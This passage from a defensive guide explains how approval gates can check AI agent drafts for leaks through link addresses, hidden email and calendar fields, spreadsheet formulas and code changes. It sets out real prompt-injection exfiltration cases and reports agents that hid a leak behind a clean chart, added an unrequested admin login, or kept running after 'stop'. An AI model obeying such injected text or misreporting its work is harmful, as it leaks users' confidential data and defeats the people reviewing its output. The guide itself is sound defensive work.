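| Its registration had expired, so researchers could buy it | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Its purpose was to record incoming requests | Google Antigravity, a programming tool |

OpenAI adds that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at an approved domain and end at the attacker's. It also warns that a strict list of domains causes frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings.

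Under OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT, the agent may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects public web pages, has already recorded that exact, complete address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded was published independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning.

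An attacker can still send information through the choice of address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* gives the example of a site with 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. Each request then conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, so 1,500 bytes would take some 2,300 requests instead of one. A draft with three links could leak about 15 bits this way, which is far too little for a price list but enough to reveal to a competitor whether Marta's company will bid. Rehberger also worries that some of a vendor's developers may not know about the rule. OpenAI's earlier version of it was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

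A gate's list of exact addresses should not include an address just because the agent found it in something it read. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and any link on a page it had already opened. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul used that last permission to lead Claude through his own pages letter by letter, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the permission.

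### Checking the addresses in a draft

For an email or document, the gate can work through these steps before Marta sees anything:

1. Read the draft's structure in the way a mail program would, and list every address in it. Style sheets, fonts and background pictures can cause requests too. A simple search for the usual link notation would repeat the mistake of Copilot's filter.
2. Remove all remote images. If the email needs a picture, such as the company's logo, put the picture itself in the email.
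3. Compare each remaining address with a list of exact endpoints, meaning the domain, the path and the permitted values in the query. Hold anything else for a decision.
4. If the words of a link look like an address or name a site, compare them with the real target, and hold the draft if the domains differ.
5. Show the approver the full address of each link next to its words, with the domain highlighted. The comparison for look-alike domains applies here as well.

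Marta's company might add its order sheet, which is hosted on docs.google.com, to the list. Under step 3, this permits only the sheet's exact address, so a link to a form on the same domain would still stop the draft, as would the sheet's address with extra text after it.

Steps 4 and 5 mainly protect recipients from false login pages. They are less useful against leaks, because Marta can't tell by reading whether a string of random characters is harmless. A shared document's address often contains an identifier of around 40 such characters, and 40 characters of base64 hold 30 bytes, which is enough for a password. Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging strings that look random, but this would also flag most links to shared documents. Only the exact comparison can distinguish those links from addresses that carry leaked data. An attacker could also split the data among several addresses, so the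 approver should see all the unlisted ones together.

Links that forward to another address are harder to handle. Reddy and Gujral advise following each link to its final destination before displaying it, but this can leak the data the gate is meant to protect, because requesting an address delivers any data in it. The gate can safely follow only addresses it already knows contain no private data. For a shortened link, it can ask the agent for the full address and refuse the draft if the agent doesn't provide one.

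Reddy and Gujral also rate human review as effective against leaks that need no click. They ran no experiments, and review is effective here only if the reviewer sees the address as text before any program requests it.

### What the rules cost

A reply like Marta's loses little without remote images. Her signature may contain a logo and social media icons loaded from the web, but the company can embed those once in its standard signature, though this makes every email larger. The quoted thread will probably contain Northfield's logo too, and the reply will look slightly barer without it.

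Newsletters are affected much more. They usually rely on remote images for their layout, and the sender counts readers by giving each recipient an image with a different address. Like the leak, this tracking puts information for the server's owner in the address, and the gate can't distinguish a subscriber number from a contract price by its form. Many senders also count clicks by routing links through the mailing company's domain. A link that displays the shop's address then points to a different domain, and step 4 would stop nearly every issue.

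The company can avoid most of this by having the agent write only the newsletter's text. After approval, the mailing system adds pictures and tracking codes from a template that an employee has checked. Because the agent never writes the picture addresses or tracking codes, it can't put anything in them. Salespeople's mail systems can add the images that track whether a customer has opened an email in the same way.

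Some links have to be unique. A meeting invitation may contain a passcode, an unsubscribe link identifies the subscriber, and a temporary download link stops working if anyone changes a character. A list of exact addresses can't include these links in advance, and a gate that trims the query would break them. For a meeting, the gate can get the link from the calendar service and insert it where the agent has left a placeholder. If only the agent can supply a unique link, the gate should hold it until Marta opens the service it supposedly comes from and finds the same address there.

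## Checking recipients, permissions and other settings of a staged item

A draft can go to the wrong people even if every word and link in it is correct. A mail program, calendar or code-hosting site stores a *staged* item, one that is ready and waiting for release, as text plus fields that determine who receives the text, who may change it and where replies go. The agent fills in these fields as well as the text, so an injected instruction can alter one field and leave the body as Marta would want it.

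### Fields that change the effect but not the text

The table lists what programs commonly do, but programs differ and change with updates. A *branch* (third row from the end) is one of several parallel versions of the same code.

| Draft and field | Usually displayed | Usually folded away | Harm if altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: blind copy | The To line | The Bcc line, until someone turns it on | An outsider gets the email without the other recipients knowing |
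| Email: reply-to | The sender's name | The address that replies go to | Answers, with the quoted thread, go to the attacker |
| Email: sender alias | The sender's name | The exact address, sometimes the whole From line | The email has the authority of another role, such as the accounts department |
| Email: attachment version | File name and size | The file's date and contents | The recipient gets old prices, or a copy with internal comments |
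| Document: sharing scope | A share button | Who can open the file and what they may do | Outsiders can read or edit it |
| Invitation: guests | A few names and a total | The other names, and the addresses | An outsider gets the details and can join |
| Invitation: organiser | A name | The address behind it | Guests trust and answer the wrong person |
| Invitation: meeting link | A label or a "join" button | The web address | Guests reach a false login page or the attacker's own call |
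| Form: hidden fields | Nothing | Every name and value | The form changes another account or submits another price |
| Code change: target branch | The branch's name | What the company does with that branch | Unfinished code reaches customers |
| Code change: file permissions | A pair of numbers | Their meaning | A file that only held data can run as a program |
| Code change: author lines | A name, often a picture | The email address behind the name | The change seems to come from a trusted colleague |

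Outlook can hide some of a draft's address fields. In the new version, users turn on the Bcc line under Options, according to Microsoft's *Show, hide, and view the Bcc (blind carbon copy) field in Outlook*. In a browser, both the Bcc and From lines may be missing, and MSOutlook.info's *Always show the Bcc and From field in Outlook on the Web* quotes a user who turned on the Bcc line for one message and found it gone in the next. The remedy is to display the line. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that model approvers refused an unrequested blind copy once their view listed it.

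Google's *Send emails from a different address or alias* explains that Gmail keeps the reply-to address in the account settings, so Marta has no reason to look for it in the window where she reads the draft. But an agent that submits a complete message can set a different reply-to address for that message alone.

The gate can check an attachment by computing its *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, and comparing it with the hash of the approved version in the company's records. This does not work if the attachment is a link to a shared file, because anyone with editing rights can change the file after Marta sends the email.

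Reading a document doesn't show who has access to it, because the sharing settings are stored separately. On many services, a file also inherits access from its folder. If the agent moves the order sheet into a folder that Northfield can open, Northfield gains access to the sheet even though nobody shared it directly. The gate should query the service for everyone who will have access after the change, including through folders and groups, and show Marta anyone who would gain access.

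Hidden form fields usually contain routine data, such as a product number or a random code that protects the site against forged submissions. The approver couldn't judge these values even if she saw them. The approval gate can instead record the form as the site delivered it and report only the hidden values that have changed since. If the attacker controls the site, he also sets the original values, so this comparison won't detect them.

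Git, the system most programmers use to record code changes, accepts any author name and email address that its user enters, so without a cryptographic signature the name on a review page is weak evidence of who wrote the change. Git also records whether a file may run as a program. A change that only turns this setting on appears in review as a note that the mode went from 100644 to 100755, with no altered lines to read.

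The target branch is easier to see, but on GitHub whoever proposed a change can switch its target branch after opening the review. Another problem, described in *Guarded Commits* (2026), is that an agent's process may hold the merge credential while a person reviews the changes elsewhere. The gate therefore has to check the branch again at merge time.

### An invitation with one altered field

After reading Northfield's email, Marta asks her agent to set up a half-hour call with Piet from Northfield and her colleague Anna, on Tuesday at ten, about the early delivery. Google's *Events*, the reference page for its calendar format, lists more than 40 top-level fields. Eight are enough for the example:

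| Field | Value in the draft | What the gate compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Early October delivery | The subject in Marta's request | Matches |
| Time | 13 October 2026, 10:00 to 10:30 | "Tuesday at ten", "half an hour" | Matches |
| Time zone | Marta's own | Her calendar settings | Matches |
| Guests | Piet and Anna, with addresses | The names in the request, the addresses in the company's contacts | Matches |
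| Organiser | Marta | The account that will send the invitation | Matches |
| Meeting link | A video call | The address that the calendar service created | Matches |
| Description | One sentence about the delivery | Nothing, since the agent wrote it | Marta reads it |
| Guests can modify the event | On | No mention in the request; Google's default is off | Hold |

The altered field is the last one. If Northfield's calendar supports such changes, whoever reads Piet's mailbox can open the event a day later and replace the meeting link. Anna then joins the attacker's call from an invitation that Marta sent. Every visible detail of the invitation was correct when Marta approved it.

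Marta's request doesn't mention this setting, and few requests would, so the gate needs a default to compare it with. Google's own defaults are a poor choice for some fields. For example, they let guests invite others and see the full guest list. A company that doesn't want this has to write down its own defaults.

Some of the matches are less secure than they look. As with any other link, the gate has to compare the meeting link's address, not its label. Google can return an event with some guests left out, which it marks with a field called `attendeesOmitted`. A gate that ignores this field may approve an incomplete list. The organiser is safer to match because Google lets a program set the organiser field only when importing an event, so an agent without an import tool can't forge it this way.

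A person should read an event's description alongside its guest list. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo disclosed an attack in which an ordinary calendar invitation carried instructions for Gemini. Doyle (2026) reports in *Researchers Show How Calendar Invites Can Be Weaponized in Google Gemini* that the attack relied entirely on natural language. Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of private meetings into its description, which in many companies the event's participants could read. According to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026), Google's separate detection model had passed the instructions because they appeared safe. The summary would have done no harm if only the user could see the event.

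### Tracing each value to the request or a trusted record

The gate can make the comparison in the example for every field. It looks for the field's value in the user's request, in a record the company maintains, or in a list of fixed defaults, and holds the draft if the value is in none of them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which someone approves a manifest that names the objects to change, the permitted changes, and everything that must stay the same. Listing what must stay the same is useful for settings like sharing scope, which a request rarely mentions. But in the experiments with independent approval, the researchers wrote the task specifications by hand. Marta won't write a manifest for each phone call, so a company would need templates for its common tasks.

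When a request names a recipient, the agent has to turn that name into an address. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an approval step that stores the tool's parameters together with the "resolved entities", meaning the particular person or object each name was matched to. If the company employs two Annas, the approver can then see which one the agent picked. The approval step should look up the address in the contacts itself, and the agent must not be able to edit them. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the agent add the attacker's address to the contacts and then use it.

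FireTail's 2025 calendar tests show why the gate shouldn't rely on the agent to report what a record contains. vict0ni reports that invisible characters in an invitation could override the description, meeting link and organiser's details that Gemini gave the user. The researchers could make Gemini present a former US president as the organiser and process a malicious meeting link. The attack worked once the invitation arrived in the calendar, even if the user hadn't accepted it.

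Google dismissed the findings as social engineering and, according to BGR, argued that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". That is hard to accept for an agent that prepares drafts, because if Marta asks it to write to the organiser of a meeting, a false organiser becomes a recipient. However, FireTail tested only what Gemini reported and did not show such a draft.

A gate that reads the organiser from the event's organiser field would not be affected by hidden text in the title. It would still have to distinguish events the company created from invitations strangers sent. A stranger can put any link in their own invitation, so the link is untrusted content even though the company's calendar stores it.

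Tracing also stops legitimate drafts. Northfield may really have a new logistics manager and ask Marta to copy him in. His address appears only in Northfield's email, but an attacker's address would appear there too. The gate stops both, so Marta should phone Northfield on a number she already has to check.

### Flagging first-time recipients

A misspelt address is usually one the company has never emailed before. The ninth address in Marta's copy line, for example, won't appear in the company's log of sent mail.

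Mail programs have had a rough version of this check for years. Google's *Gmail unintended external reply warnings* (2017) announced a warning for replies to people outside the organisation who were not in the user's contacts and did not regularly correspond with the user. Once the user dismissed the warning, Gmail would not show it again for that recipient. Google's help page now describes warnings for new messages too, but still exempts anyone in the company directory or the user's contacts.

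Microsoft's notice for external recipients, one of its MailTips, is off by default, according to *MailTips in Exchange Online*. Microsoft also notes that it doesn't evaluate some outside distribution groups, where one address can stand for many people. *Configure custom MailTips for recipients in Exchange Online* says MailTips appear when a user opens an addressed message from the Drafts folder, so Marta benefits from opening the agent's draft in Outlook. If she approves it in the agent's own window, she may never see the notice, and the gate has to check the recipients itself.

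A recipient's familiarity is weak evidence that they should get this particular email. If an attacker has broken into Northfield's mailbox, the contract prices go to an address that Marta writes to every week. An attacker without such a mailbox can become a known correspondent by sending a harmless enquiry and waiting for an answer. The gate could also check content, and flag an email that sends a known supplier a spreadsheet for the first time.

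The number of false alarms depends on the user's job. A salesperson who writes to new customers all day would get a warning on most drafts. The gate can reduce false alarms by skipping the warning when the user typed the new address into the request. It then warns only about new addresses that came from somewhere else, which are worth interrupting the user for.

### Rejecting fields that the tool does not declare

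An agent operates a tool by sending it named values. The tool's *schema* lists the names it accepts and the type of value for each. Suppose the schema of a reply tool lists a recipient, a subject and a body, and the agent also sends a value named `bcc`. A tool that allows unlisted names may pass the value on to the mail service, which then sends a blind copy. With a *closed* schema, the tool rejects any call that contains an unlisted name. Silently dropping the extra value would be safe for this email, but nobody would learn that the agent had tried to add a blind copy.

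This check is easy to run and needs no judgement, but it covers only field names. Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains that a program creates a Gmail draft by putting the entire message, including all its recipients and its reply-to address, into a single encoded field named `raw`. A call with a blind-copy recipient inside `raw` therefore satisfies a closed schema. Google's calendar format also has "shared extended properties", which accept any name and any text, and Google copies them to the other guests' calendars. Marta's contract prices could reach those guests this way, through a field that the schema declares.

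The gate can close both openings by giving the agent a narrower tool that accepts only the recipients, subject, body and attachments. The gate's own code then assembles the message. The tool itself has to be trustworthy, since attackers have distributed an email tool that copied messages to an outsider even when the agent called it correctly.

The gate also has to check that the version being sent is the one that was approved. A Gmail draft keeps its identifier when a program replaces the message inside it, and the program can also supply a new message in the request to send. If the gate records only the identifier of the draft Marta approved, the email that is sent may have different recipients from the one she read.

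## Checking spreadsheets and CSV files for formulas

A spreadsheet attached to a draft can contain instructions that the recipient's software runs. Each cell holds either data, such as a price, or a *formula*, which is an instruction to calculate something. The software normally displays only a formula's result, so a cell that reads 500 may contain the number 500 or a formula that multiplies 40 by 12.50. A reader can't tell which without clicking on the cell.

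Excel's file format, .xlsx, records whether each cell holds a number, text or a formula. A CSV (comma-separated values) file is plain text, with a line for each row and a comma between cells, so it can't record cell types. The program that opens the file usually treats a cell beginning with an equals sign as a formula. If a customer types `=1+1` into a web shop's comment box, the shop stores those four characters, but an employee who opens the exported comments in Excel sees a 2. Planting a harmful formula this way is called *formula injection* or CSV injection.

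In *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, Karl, Bettels and colleagues (2025) examined four Java libraries for writing CSV files and found that none protected against formula injection. Among 45 open-source applications, they found eight in which users' text could reach a CSV export. In four of those, an ordinary user could attack someone with more privileges. An agent that copies strangers' comments into a CSV file creates the same problem, even if it copies them accurately and follows no injected instructions.

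### What a formula can do

Some functions, such as IMAGE and WEBSERVICE in Excel or IMPORTDATA in Google Sheets, load content from a web address. A formula can add the contents of other cells to that address, which sends them to the server's owner. A remote image in an email can leak data the same way, but the agent has to write the data into the image's address beforehand. A formula reads the cells when the program calculates it, so it can send figures that Northfield enters after Marta has approved the file, and searching the draft for leaked prices would find nothing.

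Karl and colleagues tested eight spreadsheet programs and recorded web requests from formulas in Excel, LibreOffice and OpenOffice. Only desktop Excel on Windows could also start another program, through an old, undocumented use of formulas. They recorded no web requests from Google Sheets, although its functions do fetch web addresses once a user allows it.

A formula can also cause harm without making an automatic request. It can use the HYPERLINK function to put a misleading link in a cell, or it can calculate the wrong total.

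### Which warnings the recipient gets

Excel blocks the WEBSERVICE function by default and displays a bar with an "Enable Content" button, according to a configuration guide from DISA (2026), the US military's information technology agency. Clicking the button also marks the file as trusted. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* describes similar default prompts for database connections, links to other workbooks, and "linked data types", whose setting also controls the IMAGE function. Excel does not start other programs from a formula unless someone has changed a setting.

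These warnings depend on where the file came from. PromptArmor's *CellShock* lists five situations where they did not seem to appear, including when the file or folder was already marked as trusted and when the user had created the workbook on the same computer. Agents often work in workbooks that the user created on the same computer.

Google Sheets blocks IMAGE and the import functions until the user allows access. Poehnelt (2024) explains in *Google Sheets API* that a program can give that permission itself by changing a property of the spreadsheet, even before it adds any formulas. A gate should therefore check this property too. In the forum thread *Unresolvable error message*, a user reports that the permission covers every fetching function in the file and that the only buttons are "Learn more" and "Allow access". A user in another thread, *Warning*, had to search for the cells responsible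 because the message did not list them.

LibreOffice has the safest default for CSV files. Its import dialog has had an "Evaluate formulas" option since version 7.3. According to LibreOffice's *core.git*, this option is off by default, so LibreOffice imports formulas as text. For links to outside data, it shows a warning with an "Allow Updating" button.

None of these warnings covers a formula that produces a wrong total, because it uses only ordinary arithmetic. When a warning does appear, someone at Northfield who trusts Marta has to answer it. Google's *CSV formula injection* argues that the program that opens a CSV file should deal with formulas, not the one that creates it. That would be tidier, but, as with remote images, it depends on Northfield's settings. MITRE's *CWE-1236*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates the effectiveness of relying on the opening program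 as "Limited" because it often depends on users acting safely.

### Keeping text from becoming a formula

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, provides the most widely used guidance. Its *CSV Injection* lists six characters that should not begin a cell: the equals, plus, minus and at signs, the tab and the carriage return. Its *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) adds the line feed and the full-width versions of the signs. A gate has to check the start of every cell in the finished file, because a comma or quotation mark in a stranger's text can end one cell and begin another.

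As an alternative, OWASP suggests putting every cell in double quotes, adding an apostrophe at the front, and doubling any quotation marks inside. `=1+2` then becomes `"'=1+2"`, which a spreadsheet should read as text. Excel can undo this. In *Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel*, the programmer xxgreg describes opening such a file, clicking into the cell and out again, and saving. The apostrophe and the quotes were gone, and the cell displayed 3 when the file was reopened.

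OWASP's newer guide therefore recommends a tab inside the quotes, which it says survives saving in Excel, but the tab is also on OWASP's list of dangerous characters. Symfony's *CVE-2021-41270* says the web framework first used a tab, then switched to an apostrophe because OWASP had added the tab to that list. OWASP says no way of cleaning a CSV file is safe for all spreadsheet programs and everything that later reads the file, so the company has to test its choice in the programs its recipients use.

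A native spreadsheet file is better than a CSV for people. The gate's code can store each piece of outside text in an .xlsx file as text, so Excel doesn't interpret it as a formula. Google Sheets gives developers the same choice through its RAW and USER_ENTERED modes. *Value render & input options*, from the manual for SheetDB, a service that writes to Google Sheets, explains that `=1+2` stays text in RAW mode and becomes a formula in USER_ENTERED mode, which is SheetDB's default. Saving the workbook as CSV removes the protection because it discards the cell types.

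If the draft is supposed to contain formulas, the gate can keep a list of allowed functions, such as SUM, ROUND and IF, and hold any formula that uses a function not on it. A list of forbidden functions would be weaker, since it would miss any new function that fetches a URL. The gate must also look for links to other workbooks and for formulas outside cells, such as those in named ranges and conditional formatting rules.

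### Negative numbers, phone numbers and re-imports

Suppose a CSV file of payments contains a refund of -5. A gate that applies the apostrophe rule literally turns this number into text. Excel's SUM function skips text in a range of cells, so the gate makes the total 5 too high, an error an attacker might have wanted.

csv-pipe's *Security*, the documentation of a small CSV library, describes a filter that adds the apostrophe to text but leaves numbers and dates alone. This works while the software still knows which is which. A gate that receives a finished CSV file can instead accept any cell that consists entirely of one number, with an optional sign and decimal point. It would pass -5 but hold -2+3, which a spreadsheet may display as 1.

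A phone number beginning +44 20 fails that test because of the space. In a column of phone numbers, the gate can also accept a plus sign followed by digits and spaces. It should not accept hyphens, because a spreadsheet might calculate +44-20 as 24.

The apostrophe causes further trouble when another program imports the file. A phone system may read it as part of the number and fail to dial. A customer database may store it permanently, so a later search for the correct number finds nothing. LibreOffice's *Add option to CSV import to disable formula injection* quotes advice to add a prefix if people will view the file in a spreadsheet, and to add nothing if programs will exchange it. For a file that must serve both purposes, the advice is to "give up". Marta's company can instead produce an .xlsx file for people and an unaltered CSV file for the importing program. Someone may still double-click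 the CSV file, so the gate should send it directly to that program where possible.

### Three disclosures about spreadsheet assistants

PromptArmor has demonstrated attacks on three assistants that edit spreadsheets. In each case the user brought an outside data set into a workbook with a confidential financial model, and the data set contained instructions in text the same colour as its background.

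| Assistant and date of report | How the data left | Had a person approved the edit? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel, November 2025 | An IMAGE formula | Yes, but the prompt did not show the formula | Anthropic added a warning that shows it |
| Ramp's Sheets AI, February 2026 | An IMAGE formula | No, the product did not ask | Ramp said it had resolved the issue on 16 March |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026 | A script from outside | No, although the user had turned off automatic edits | Only an automated reply from OpenAI by 27 May |

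The Claude user had asked for a chart comparing the company's growth with the industry's. According to PromptArmor, the approval prompt was labelled "Add visualization" and showed that Claude wanted to set a range of cells. The user agreed, and Excel requested a single-pixel white image from an address containing a summary of the company's finances. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, concluded that there was an error, and put an ordinary chart over it, so the finished sheet looked clean even though the data had already been sent.

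When an AI assistant inserts a formula containing a web address into an open spreadsheet, the program requests that address immediately. Reviewing the spreadsheet afterwards is too late to prevent the request, so the formula has to be checked before the assistant inserts it.

PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* confirms that Anthropic's new warning appears in red and includes the full formula. In PromptArmor's tests, the warning did not always appear, possibly because a model controlled when it was shown. It also left out invisible characters, so an address could still contain data hidden from the approver. PromptArmor suspected that an attacker could make the address more convincing by forwarding the request through a reputable site. That may not work in Excel, which blocks redirected addresses according to Microsoft's *IMAGE function*.

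A formula check would not have stopped the attack described in PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*. An outside script ran with the permissions that the user had given the ChatGPT extension. It found a link to another workbook in the stolen data, followed it, and eventually copied 12 workbooks. The "stop" button did not interrupt it. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* reports that when ChatGPT's spreadsheet extension does ask for approval to edit, it asks once per session, so a user who agrees to a harmless first edit has also agreed to later ones.

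### Finding one odd formula among 200

When Marta asks an agent to build a spreadsheet, she expects formulas, so finding them isn't a sign of a hidden payload. The gate has to check whether each formula resembles those in neighbouring cells and does what she asked.

In this example, Marta wants a purchase order for 200 items from Northfield, with a total for each item and a grand total. The items are in rows 2 to 201, with quantities in column B, prices in column C and item totals in column D. The agent has read a file from Northfield that contains an injected instruction, and one formula in column D is wrong.

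Row 118 lists 40 boards at €12.50 each, which should cost €500. The formula takes the price from the row below, €21.50, and gives €860, so the grand total is €90,360 instead of €90,000. Marta won't find a 0.4% difference odd, and she is unlikely to click through 200 cells.

Comparing the formulas as text doesn't help, because the correct ones all differ too: `=B2*C2` is followed by `=B3*C3`. The gate can rewrite each cell reference as a position relative to the formula's own cell, which gives a canonical form. Excel has a notation for this, called R1C1. All the correct formulas then become identical, and Marta needs to read only three lines:

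| Cells in column D | Formula, in words | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 2 to 117 and 119 to 201 | Quantity on this row × price on this row | 199 |
| Row 118 | Quantity on this row × price on the next row | 1 |
| Row 202 | Sum of the 200 cells above | 1 |

An allowed list would have passed row 118, since multiplication is harmless in itself. The gate should also include plain numbers in the comparison, because the agent could have written 860 into the cell without a formula. It should show every pattern with its count, not only the rarest, because if an attacker had altered 120 of the 200 formulas, the 80 correct ones would look like the exceptions.

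The approval gate has to build the reviewer's view from the stored formulas. Google Sheets lets a program request these instead of the displayed values. An .xlsx file also stores a last result for each formula. Some viewers display that result without recalculating it, and the software that wrote the file could have put any number there. The gate should therefore recalculate the sheet with web access switched off.

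Comparing neighbouring formulas fails if all 200 are wrong in the same way, for instance if each adds 2% to the price. Marta asked for quantity times price, so as a second check the gate's own code can multiply columns B and C row by row, add the products, and compare the sum with the grand total. This also catches the error in row 118, though it doesn't show which row is wrong. A false price in column C would pass both checks, so the gate also has to compare the prices with the contract.

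Legitimate exceptions will cause false alarms. If three items have a bulk discount, their formulas form a separate pattern, and Marta has to confirm that the discount is real. That takes her a minute if the gate lists the three rows together. The method doesn't save much reading on a sheet where every row follows its own rule, such as a budget with a different assumption for each department, because there are too many patterns.

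## Reading a code change prepared by an agent

Marta could check her purchase order against a total calculated another way, but a programmer who asks an agent for a new feature has nothing similar to check against, because many different code changes could provide the feature. In this invented example, Jonas maintains the website where the furniture maker's suppliers log in. When his agent prepares a code change, he has to read it before he merges it.

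NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that researchers at the University of Missouri-Kansas City examined 6,480 requests to merge a code change in 300 of the most active public repositories. They found that 73% of the merged changes had received no substantive review from a person or a program. The figure doesn't separate corrected typos from risky changes or show how often a careful reader would notice a planted flaw. Even a careful reader can't notice a flaw that the review page doesn't display.

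### What the difference view leaves out

Reviewers read code changes in a *difference view*, or diff, which compares the new version of each file with the old one. Removed lines have a minus sign and added lines a plus sign, with about three unchanged lines on either side. An altered line appears twice, in its old and new forms. This works well for small edits to code that people wrote by hand, because a reviewer can check the 12 lines that changed without reading the other 5,000.

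It works badly for files that people don't write by hand. A *lock file*, for example, lists the exact version, download address and hash of every outside package that a program uses. *Minified* code has had its spaces removed and its names shortened by a tool, so that web pages load faster. Review pages differ, but most treat such files roughly as follows:

| Part of the change | What the view commonly shows | What Jonas can do |
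|---|---|---|
| Lock file | A folded entry with a count of changed lines | Regenerate it and check where each package comes from |
| Generated or minified code | A folded entry, or one line thousands of characters long | Rebuild it and compare |
| Compiled program or other binary file | A note that the file changed | Rebuild it from its source, or refuse it |
| Image | The file's name, or the old and new pictures at reduced size | Open it at full size |
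| Very long file | A button that loads the changes | Load them, or ask for a smaller change |
| Large file stored outside the repository | A hash and a size | Download the file and compare it with a known copy |
| Unchanged code around an edit | About three lines on each side | Open the whole file |

GitHub collapses files it recognises as generated, and the repository's `.gitattributes` file can mark others to be collapsed too. Jonas should check any change to `.gitattributes` before he relies on the view. He should also turn off the option that hides spacing changes, because in Python the spaces at the start of a line determine when the line runs. If the agent has moved a block of code, the view shows a long deletion and a separate long addition, which makes a small alteration inside the block hard to see. Git's command line can colour moved lines differently, so that an altered line stands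 out. Finding reordered characters requires the separate scan described earlier.

A diff shows only what changed, so it can't highlight a line that should have been added but wasn't. Zhang's *Could Code Review Have Prevented WP2Shell?* describes a real case in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. WordPress accepts several requests in one bundle. It keeps one list with the result of checking each request and another with the code that should carry it out. The merged code from an attempt to fix a crash gives a malformed request an entry in the first list but not in the second. The lists are then out of step, so WordPress can check a request by the rules for one operation and carry out another. Together with a second flaw, this let strangers run their own code on a site without logging in.

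Each line of that correction looks reasonable. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to know that two lists must stay the same length, and only the code that uses them, further down, shows this. Jonas should open the whole file whenever a change touches code that checks requests.

### A reading order by consequence

Review pages usually list files alphabetically, so Jonas might be most attentive while reading a file of button colours. It would be better for him to start with the files where a bad line would do the most damage, or do it soonest.

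Before reading any code, the reviewer should get the list of changed files from Git, not from the agent's summary, and check whether his request explains each one. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports a test by the security company DeepKeep in which a developer asked for a basic information page. The model also added a login system with an administrator account, without indicating that it had gone beyond the task. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and the article doesn't give its success rates. Still, a reviewer can see from the file list alone that the change includes login files, which an information page doesn't need.

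*Build and deployment settings* come first. They control how the company's servers build, test and release the code. Some servers test a proposed change before anyone approves it, so its settings can take effect while Jonas is still reading them. The company should make its servers wait for approval whenever a change alters these settings. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that agents running at this stage have a command line and can often reach access keys.

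Setup scripts belong in the same group. Researchers at Mozilla built a repository that contained no malicious code, according to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026). A setup script fetched the harmful part from outside when it ran, so neither a reviewer nor a scanning tool could have found it in the files. The researchers want coding agents to show what a command will execute, not just the command itself. Until agents do that reliably, Jonas should refuse any script that downloads something and runs it without first checking the download against a known hash.

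*Agent instruction files*, such as AGENTS.md, describe a project's conventions to coding agents. One bad line in them can affect every later draft, including drafts that Jonas's colleagues request. He should read these files as raw text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* points out that GitHub hides some parts of a formatted file, while most agents receive all of it. The Ghostcommit demonstration, which the Missouri researchers disclosed in July 2026, placed its instructions in an image, so reviewers should open every image in a change, especially any that an instruction file mentions.

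The coding tool matters as well as the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same Claude Sonnet model followed the instructions hidden in the image in two tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in Claude Code. If Jonas's company switches tools, its earlier test results no longer apply, even if the model stays the same.

*Lock files* come third, because they determine whose code the company will download and run. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that GitHub's Copilot agent could deliver a payload in a lock file, which programmers rarely read. Reviewers should therefore check that every download address in the file belongs to the registry they expect. They should check any new package separately, even if its address is correct.

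*Access checks* are the lines of code that decide who may see or change something. A single altered character can weaken one, and people who already had access won't notice because the site works as before. A program can recognise the first three groups by file name, but access checks are scattered through ordinary code, so the company needs a list of the files and functions that contain them. GitHub can then require a named person's approval for any change to those files. The list should also include the file that names these people.

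Jonas reviews the *ordinary code* last. He checks that each edit serves his request and asks about anything whose purpose he can't explain. For example, a long run of numbers in a routine file could be a colour table or the company's encoded passwords.

A gate can sort the first three groups automatically, so reading in this order adds little work for Jonas. The order doesn't make the last group, the ordinary code, safe. If he runs out of time before reaching it, he should ask the agent for a smaller change instead of approving the rest unread.

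### Rebuilding generated files instead of reading them

A generated file is the output of a program, so anyone with the same program and inputs can produce it again. Suppose the agent's change includes a minified file of 300,000 characters. At 80 characters a line, that is 3,750 lines of code without meaningful names, and a payload might be 30 characters long. Jonas would have to read all of it and know what each line was supposed to do.

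The gate can do this instead:

1. Collect the hand-written files from which the tool generates the minified one, and let Jonas review the changes to them.
2. Start a clean machine that the agent can't reach and that holds no passwords.
3. Install the version of the tool that the company normally uses, and run it on the reviewed files.
4. Compare the hash of the result with the hash of the agent's file.

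If the hashes match, the agent added nothing to the generated file, and Jonas's review of the hand-written code covers both. A difference of even one character between the two versions of the file makes the comparison fail, and the gate can then replace the agent's version with the rebuilt one. It should still report the mismatch to Jonas, as it does the invisible characters it removes.

Harmless mismatches are common at first. Some tools write the current time into their output, or process files in whatever order the computer supplies them. A newer version of the tool may also generate shorter names. Programmers call a build *reproducible* if the same inputs always give the same bytes, and making an old project's build reproducible can take days. Until then, replacing the agent's file every time is simpler than investigating each mismatch.

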